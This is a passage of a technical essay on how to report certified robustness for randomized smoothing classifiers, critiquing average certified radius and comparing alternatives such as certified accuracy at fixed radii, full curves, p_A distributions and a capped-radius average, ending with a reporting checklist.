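A Pareto frontier keeps settings that happened to do well on the test images and drops those that happened to do badly, so on average its settings score better on those images than they would on new ones. This bias should be small for the thresholds of a single ACES system, because neighbouring thresholds give the same answers on nearly all images and chance therefore affects them similarly. It is larger for separately trained networks. A curve showing every setting in the sweep doesn't have this bias, as long as nobody used the test images to choose the system.

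The remedy is to choose settings on one set of images and report results on another. The chosen settings stay in the plot even if some are dominated on the new images. Chen and colleagues certified every hundredth image of the ImageNet validation set, which leaves 49,500 for choosing thresholds and noise levels. On CIFAR-10, one would have to hold out some training images, because a network does better on images it has trained on than on new ones.

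Sun and colleagues varied when their recipe discards hard pictures. At σ = 0.5, the ACR was 0.738 after 50 passes through the data, 0.760 after 70, 0.751 after 90, 0.746 after 110 and 0.738 after 130. The published recipe uses 70, and the results for 70 in this comparison match the headline test results exactly, so the choice apparently relied on the test pictures. The ACR rises and falls smoothly, which suggests that most of the recipe's advantage is real, but even a bias of 0.003 would matter in the comparison with CAT-RS.

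### The order can depend on the number of copies

A larger certification budget raises every ACR, but by different amounts. The constant classifier and the accurate one with p_A = 0.9 from Sun and colleagues' two-class example illustrate this when σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Certification budget N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
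| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice even though both classifiers stay the same. These values assume that exactly 90% of the copies are classified correctly. Real counts vary, and because the radius rises more and more steeply with the count, this variation adds roughly 0.007 to the accurate classifier's average at N = 200. That cancels its deficit, so the last row is really a tie. At N = 300 the constant classifier leads, 1.00 to about 0.98.

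A gap between two ACRs therefore holds only for the values of N and α used to measure it. Two papers that used different values can't be compared by ACR alone, however many test images they used.

### More radius from the same network

Even when the average number of copies per picture is fixed, ACR depends on how the procedure divides them among pictures. Chen and colleagues first run 1% of the maximum number of copies to get a rough interval for p_A. They then look up the smallest number of copies that keeps the expected loss of radius, compared with using the maximum, below a set limit such as 0.05. Pictures with a p_A near 1 get many copies, because extra copies lengthen their radii most, while those with a p_A near one half need few.

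The next table is for one ImageNet network, trained with Consistency at σ = 0.5, on the same 500 pictures throughout.

| Copies per picture | Average | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | 22,200 | 0.752 | 50.2% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 0% |
| Same for all | 144,400 | 0.831 | 50.2% | 43.4% | 33.4% | 0% |
| Adapted, up to 500,000 | 144,220 | 0.856 | 50.2% | 42.8% | 34.2% | 29.8% |

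With the same network, ACR rises by 0.104 from the first row to the last, which is more than the margin for 500 pictures. Certified accuracy hardly changes up to radius 1.5, but at radius 2.0 it jumps from zero to 29.8% because easy pictures can now get 500,000 copies, which raises their maximum radius from 1.95 to 2.10. At σ = 1.0 and with 250 minutes of computing, adapted sampling gives an ACR of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for equal budgets.

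The published procedure has a flaw, though probably a small one. It uses the first batch of copies to choose the class and the number of copies, then includes that batch in the final tally. The ordinary confidence bound assumes that neither choice depended on the counted copies. Drawing fresh copies for the tally would fix this.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the usual Clopper–Pearson bound with a less conservative, randomized one. The usual bound is conservative because a count from N copies can take only N + 1 values. If the true p_A is above α^(1/N), the bound never overestimates it, although an error rate of one in a thousand is allowed. The randomized bound uses this allowance by drawing a random number W between 0 and 1. When all copies agree, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/N) instead of α^(1/N).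 With 100,000 copies and W = 0.5, this raises the largest radius from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ.

This bound is strictly better for certificates but awkward for ACR. If W falls below α, which happens one time in a thousand, the bound excludes every value of p_A below 1, and the formula taken literally gives an infinite radius. If 1,000 of 10,000 test pictures have unanimous votes, we would expect about one of them to get an infinite radius, which would make the ACR infinite. An average based on this bound therefore needs a cap on the radius.

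Voráček also proposes confidence sequences, which give a bound after every copy and keep all the bounds valid together with probability 1 − α. CERTIFY could then stop as soon as the bounds establish whether a picture is robust at a given radius, or continue past 100,000 copies if they don't. One version updates its bound whenever the number of copies reaches a power of two, 2^k, and allows an error of α/(k(k + 1)) each time. This flexibility reduces the largest radius after 131,072 unanimous copies to about 3.73σ, from 3.88σ for a test with that number fixed in advance. Confidence sequences therefore suit certified accuracy at a chosen radius better than they suit ACR.

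### Training the same network again

Sun and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 recipe three times at each noise level, with different random seeds. The third column gives the mean and standard deviation of those runs.

| σ | Headline ACR | Three runs | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.564 | 0.5613 ± 0.0022 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.7587 ± 0.0011 | 0.757 |
| 1.0 | 0.844 | 0.8434 ± 0.0003 | 0.815 |

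At σ = 0.25, the mean of the three runs is slightly below CAT-RS, so it does not set a record. At σ = 0.5, the lead shrinks to less than 0.002. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is much larger than the variation between runs. CAT-RS has no repeated runs, so its figure could be high or low by chance.

Three runs are weak evidence that results are stable, although Sun and colleagues take the small deviations as confirmation. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anything from half to about six times the one measured. A stable ACR also doesn't imply stable accuracy. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy varies by 0.43 points at radius 0, 0.08 at radius 1.25 and 0.25 at radius 2.25. Runs that do better at small radii seem to do worse at large ones, which would leave the area under the curve almost unchanged.

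Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.562 for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 in their main comparison, but 0.525 in their ablation study. Random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap. The weaker row also appears, with the same certified accuracy at every radius, in Jeong and Shin's 2020 paper and in the CAT-RS paper, *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022), so it was most likely copied from one of those papers. For the main comparison, Sun and colleagues trained on four noisy copies of each picture at a time, while the older Gaussian recipe apparently used one.

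The extra copies improve Gaussian training on both measures at all three noise levels, which reduces the advantage of other methods over it. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS, which also trains on four copies, has an ACR of 0.562 and a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 76.3%. Compared with the older Gaussian network (0.424 and 76.6%), its ACR is 0.138 higher and its accuracy is 0.3 points lower. Compared with the four-copy Gaussian network (0.486 and 81.3%), its ACR is 0.076 higher and its accuracy is five points lower.

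## What should be plotted besides average certified radius against natural accuracy?

A user who expects attacks of a known size needs one point on the curve of certified accuracy against radius, but the ACR is the area under the whole curve. The alternatives keep more of that curve, though each is less convenient in some way.

### Certified accuracy at one radius

The smallest change to the usual plot is to replace ACR on the vertical axis with certified accuracy at a chosen radius. Horváth and colleagues plot ACES this way at radii 1.0 and 2.0. These are some of their ImageNet results with Consistency training:

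| System | NAC | ACR | Certified at 1.0 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, σ = 0.5 | 57.0% | 0.806 | 42.2% | – |
| Single network, σ = 1.0 | 45.6% | 1.023 | 35.0% | 24.4% |
| ACES, σ = 0.5, θ = 0.1 | 80.0% | 0.530 | 28.2% | – |
| ACES, σ = 0.5, θ = 0.2 | 75.4% | 0.682 | 35.8% | – |
| ACES, σ = 0.5, θ = 0.3 | 68.8% | 0.744 | 39.2% | – |
| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.3 | 78.4% | 0.698 | 24.0% | 17.6% |
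| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.4 | 72.8% | 0.800 | 28.2% | 20.2% |
| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.5 | 66.8% | 0.881 | 30.4% | 22.6% |

ACES at σ = 1.0 dominates ACES at σ = 0.5 when the two are compared by ACR, but the order mostly reverses when they are compared by certified accuracy at radius 1.0. For every listed setting at σ = 1.0 with θ ≥ 0.3, some setting at σ = 0.5 has both higher natural accuracy and higher certified accuracy at that radius. At radius 2.0, only the systems at σ = 1.0 certify any inputs.

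With a percentage on both axes, a user can weigh one against the other. Suppose attackers alter a share q of the incoming pictures, chosen at random, by up to 1.0, and the user counts on an altered picture only if it has a certificate. The guaranteed accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\cdot\mathrm{NAC} + q\cdot\mathrm{CA}(1.0)$$

Among the listed thresholds at σ = 0.5, the core network alone is best if q is below about 11%. Above that, θ = 0.1 is best up to 38%, θ = 0.2 up to 66% and θ = 0.3 up to 79%. θ = 0.4 is never best, although no other setting dominates it. This is the convex hull argument from ROC plots, which works here because the two percentages and q determine a system's value.

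Raising σ doesn't make a constant classifier look good on this plot. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 10% of the images at every radius it can reach, however large σ is.

A comparison of certified accuracy at a single radius depends on which radius is chosen. At radius 1.75, the three σ = 0.5 settings of ACES in the table certify between 19.6% and 29.2% of the images. At 2.0 they certify none, because that is just above the largest radius they can certify. Someone who picks the radius after seeing the results can therefore choose one that favors a particular system. Using two or three radii, fixed beforehand and small enough for every system to certify, makes this harder.

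### The whole curve

A single number can leave out a lot about a classifier, as the results of Sun and colleagues show. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.5 have the same ACR, 0.738. One is SmoothMix, and the other two are versions of their own training recipe that discard the hard images after 50 or 130 passes through the data.

| Network | Certified at 0 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 1.0 | at 1.25 | at 1.75 |
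|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, discarding after 50 passes | 58.0% | 48.3% | 42.9% | 38.1% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 32.1% | 20.5% |
| Recipe, discarding after 130 passes | 61.4% | 50.2% | 44.2% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 19.2% |

The order of the networks reverses completely between radii 0.75 and 1.0, so the last network is the better choice against small attacks and the first is better against large ones.

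Full curves are the best choice for comparing a few finished systems when the attackers' strength is unknown. They don't work well for a sweep, because each threshold of a combined system has its own curve, and a hundred curves on one plot are unreadable. NAC also needs its own mark on the plot, because it is computed from PREDICT's answers, while the curve's starting point is computed from CERTIFY's.

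### The best noise level at each radius

For a fixed budget and confidence level, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. The idea is that a researcher first fixes a radius of interest and then develops the best model for it. Joined together, these best values form an upper envelope of the curves. This is the envelope for three training methods on CIFAR-10, with the σ that supplies each value in brackets:

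| Radius | Gaussian | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% (0.25) | 76.3% (0.25) | 76.6% (0.25) |
| 0.5 | 50.0% (0.25) | 58.8% (0.25) | 59.3% (0.25) |
| 0.75 | 34.0% (0.5) | 48.2% (0.25) | 48.3% (0.25) |
| 1.0 | 23.8% (1.0) | 38.5% (0.5) | 38.9% (0.5) |
| 1.5 | 13.1% (1.0) | 27.1% (0.5) | 29.0% (0.5) |
| 2.0 | 6.0% (1.0) | 19.3% (1.0) | 20.6% (1.0) |
| 2.5 | 2.3% (1.0) | 14.2% (1.0) | 16.1% (1.0) |

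Each column combines results from three networks, and no single network achieves every value in it. The CAT-RS network with 76.3% certified accuracy at radius 0 has 0% at 1.0, and the one with 14.2% at 2.5 has only 43.2% at radius 0. The area under the CAT-RS envelope up to radius 2.5 is about 0.94, while the largest ACR of the three networks is 0.815. Systems that choose σ for each image, like Dual Randomized Smoothing, are meant to bring a single classifier closer to the envelope.

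The envelope is therefore useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't accurately describe any single network a user could install. Printing σ and the NAC of the chosen network next to each value would fix most of this problem.

The envelope also complicates the critique of ACR. Sun and colleagues designed their recipe to neglect hard pictures, yet it has the highest envelope of their seven methods at every listed radius above 0. Its lead is less than a point up to radius 1.0 and between one and two points from 1.25 on. Either the envelope fails to reveal the neglect, just as ACR does, or the neglect matters less to a user who knows the radius and can choose σ to match. The second explanation seems closer to the truth, because low-σ networks keep many of the pictures that high-σ networks lose. The neglect does show at radius 0, where Gaussian training leads by almost five points.

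### The distribution of p_A

If the number of noisy copies differs between uses, Sun and colleagues recommend plotting the distribution of p_A, the probability of the correct class, estimated from a large number of copies, such as 100,000. For each p from 0.5 to 1, the plot shows S(p), the share of test pictures whose p_A is at least p.

Suppose one model has the larger S(p) at every p in that range. It then also has the larger ACR at the same σ. With exact probabilities, a picture reaches radius r if its p_A is at least Φ(r/σ), so certified accuracy at r is S(Φ(r/σ)). Integrating over r and changing the variable to p gives

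$$\mathrm{ACR} = \sigma\int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{S(p)}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}\,dp$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The factor multiplying S(p) is always positive, so a larger S everywhere means a larger integral. (The factor is enormous near p = 1, which is why ACR favours easy pictures.) With a finite budget, a higher p_A still can't lower the expected radius, so the result holds on average for any N and α.

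The converse does not hold. In the two-class example where the lead changed as N grew, the accurate classifier has S = 100% up to p = 0.9 and zero beyond, while the constant one has 50% throughout. Their distributions cross, and which classifier has the higher ACR depends on the budget.

A case study by Sun and colleagues uses the distribution of p_A to predict certified accuracy at another budget. The task is to certify CIFAR-10 pictures on a small device with N = 100 and α = 0.01, using networks with σ = 1.0. A search shows that a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of at least 0.81, whereas 0.69 would suffice with unlimited copies. With their recipe, 31.6% of the pictures reach 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% at the usual budget. None of this requires running the network again. The same steps in reverse turn a published certified accuracy curve into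 a distribution of p_A, so older results can be reused.

The calculation is approximate. With 100 copies, the vote share of a picture with p_A near 0.81 varies by about four percentage points, so some pictures above the cut-off fail and some below it pass. Averaging each picture's chance of passing would be more accurate and needs no extra sampling. Extrapolating to larger budgets is harder because a picture with p_A = 0.99999 gets a unanimous vote from 100,000 copies more than a third of the time, and then can't be distinguished from a picture with p_A = 1.

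Distributions of p_A at different σ can't be compared directly, because the same p_A gives twice the radius at twice the noise. The method still works for ACES at a single σ if one plots the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's probabilities, because ACES computes its radius from that number.

When two models' distributions cross, a comparison should say that neither model is better overall and give the radius at which they cross. At σ = 0.5, for example, CAT-RS certifies more pictures than the recipe up to a radius of about 0.8 (a p_A of about 0.95), and the recipe certifies more beyond it. Below a p_A of about 0.75, or a radius of 0.34, the recipe is the worst of the seven methods.

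The certified accuracy curves of two methods usually cross. Sun and colleagues list some pairs with a strict order, such as CAT-RS over SmoothMix at σ = 0.5. But comparing their seven methods at each of three noise levels gives 63 pairs, and judging by the published certified accuracies, only nine have the same order at every listed radius. A measure that requires a strict order protects against false claims of progress, but it leaves the other 54 pairs undecided and so rarely helps anyone choose a method.

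### Practice in deterministic certification

Researchers who certify without sampling mostly report certified accuracy at set radii. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with the same schedule and verifier, and tuned each one carefully. They report natural accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for each method. They limit how much each pixel value can change, so their percentages can't be compared with those for Euclidean distance.

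These are their results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255. IBP trains a network on bounds from interval arithmetic, and the other methods soften those bounds in different ways.

| Method | NAC, earlier papers | NAC, CTBENCH | Certified, earlier papers | Certified, CTBENCH | Under attack, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 67.49% | 52.85% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 77.86% | 62.84% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
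| STAPS | 79.76% | 77.05% | 62.98% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 78.82% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

Mao and colleagues treat certified accuracy as the main measure and claim a new state of the art. For IBP, the new network dominates the old one. For the other three methods, certified accuracy rises by about one point and NAC falls by between 1.3 and 2.7 points, so part of the new record is again a move along the trade-off. Readers need to check for this with certified accuracy as well as with ACR, and they can do so here because CTBENCH reports both certified accuracy and NAC.

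Accuracy under attack, shown in the last column, is also worth plotting. No attack can break a valid certificate, so the true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For MTL-IBP, it is between 64.4% and 67.7%. Adding an attack to the plot in a smoothing paper would show how much of a small certified radius is due to a fragile classifier and how much is due to a loose proof.

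Papers on deterministic certification usually train a separate network for each radius, so their results at different radii come from different networks, as in the envelope over σ. For example, the MTL-IBP network trained for changes of 8/255 has a natural accuracy of 54.28%, compared with 78.82% for the one trained for 2/255.

### What recent smoothing papers report

Of six papers from 2025 and 2026, three (Hedayatnia and colleagues, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* and *KAN-Robust-Bench*) use both a mean radius and certified accuracy. The other three do not use a mean radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy at each radius. Lin and colleagues name two measures, certified accuracy at set radii and the time taken to certify an image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results at a single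 small radius and the number of passes through the network. Six papers are too few to show whether use of ACR is declining.

Compute is a sensible third number to plot, since a method can increase its certified radius by using more noisy copies of each input. But methods that use less compute sometimes offer a different guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a quick test that sometimes approves an input even though an attack has changed the answer. They calibrate the test so that, on average, these false approvals make up at most 5% of all future inputs. If the test rejects an input, their system falls back on ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet at radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the system approves 72.35% of the pictures with 829 passes each, while smoothing alone approves 70.06% with 2,000.

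Points with different kinds of guarantee can share a plot only if each point is labelled with its kind. The new system would seem to dominate on a plot, although its guarantee is an average over inputs, whereas smoothing gives a separate guarantee for each image. Lin and colleagues' certificates should also be labelled, because their estimate of p_A comes from an approximation of the network's behaviour under noise.

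### A single number with a limit

Zhai and colleagues proposed ACR because people who have to choose a classifier want a ranking, and the same reason applies to any replacement. A plot of a hundred thresholds also needs a single number for its vertical axis.

The worst faults of ACR come from the unlimited radius, so one could cap every radius at some limit. Dividing the mean capped radius by the limit gives the average certified accuracy between zero and the limit. This is also the expected certified accuracy if every attack size in that range is equally likely. The table shows this average for the seven CIFAR-10 methods at σ = 0.5, calculated by linear interpolation between the published values.

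| Training method | ACR | Average certified accuracy, 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' recipe | 0.760 | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 49.2% | 55.1% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 49.7% | 57.7% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 49.6% | 57.3% |
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 45.9% | 57.4% |

With a limit of 1.0, the recipe drops from first place to fifth, and with a limit of 0.5 it is last. Differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful here, but most of the progress in ACR at this noise level came at radii above 0.5, and the newest methods made much of their gains above 1.0.

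The limit also changes which σ looks best. The recipe at σ = 0.25 can't certify beyond 0.95, so a limit of 1.0 doesn't change its mean radius of 0.564. It therefore scores 56.4%, compared with 49.5% at σ = 0.5, even though σ = 0.5 has the higher ACR.

A user who knows more about the likely attack sizes can weight the radii accordingly. Any choice of weights, including ACR's equal weights, is a judgement about attackers.

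### Attackers outside the plot

All these measures assume an attacker who makes a limited change to the pixels at classification time. Cullen and colleagues point out that other attackers may rotate or shift the picture, plant a backdoor during training, or steal the model. A Euclidean radius provides little or no information about resistance to these attacks, but an operator who hears the word "guarantee" may decide that no other protection is needed.

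They argue that certificates can even help an attacker, because a published radius shows where a search for adversarial examples would find nothing. They want only trusted users to see the certificates. The problem is worse in a combined system, where a radius of zero marks the pictures that the core network classified, which are the easiest to attack.

Researchers disagree about how useful a certificate is for a single incoming picture. Cullen and colleagues think the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. Zargarbashi and colleagues are more positive. They argue that if the received picture has a certificate for radius r, and the attacker can't move a picture further than r, then the classifier would have given the original the same answer. This is correct, and Cullen and colleagues accept the principle, but the user has to know the attacker's limit,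 and the answer for the original may also be wrong. In the ImageNet results above, smoothing certifies 70.06% of the pictures but only 56.08% with the right class, so about one certificate in five is for a wrong answer.

The plots use radii measured on clean pictures, and an attack that moves a picture by 0.5 can shorten its radius by 0.5. CAT-RS at σ = 0.5 certifies 50.5% of the clean pictures at radius 0.5, and those answers stay correct under such an attack. But a user who accepts an answer only if the received picture has a radius of at least 0.5 can count on just the 38.5% of pictures whose clean radius was at least 1.0. For that user, the relevant point on the curve is at twice the expected attack size.

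### A reporting checklist

- Give NAC for every system, and say whether it comes from PREDICT or from CERTIFY at radius 0.
- Give certified accuracy at two or three radii that every system can certify, chosen before the results are known.
- Show the full curve for any system that the paper recommends.
- Next to every value chosen as the best over several settings, print σ, θ and the NAC of that system.
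- If the paper reports ACR, state σ, N, α and the largest radius that the procedure can return, and add a version with a limit on the radius.
- Publish the vote counts for each picture, so that others can recompute the results for another budget and pair the pictures of two systems.
- Report the number of test pictures, the margin of error and the accuracy for each class.
- State the passes per picture, the kind of guarantee, and the kind of change it covers.
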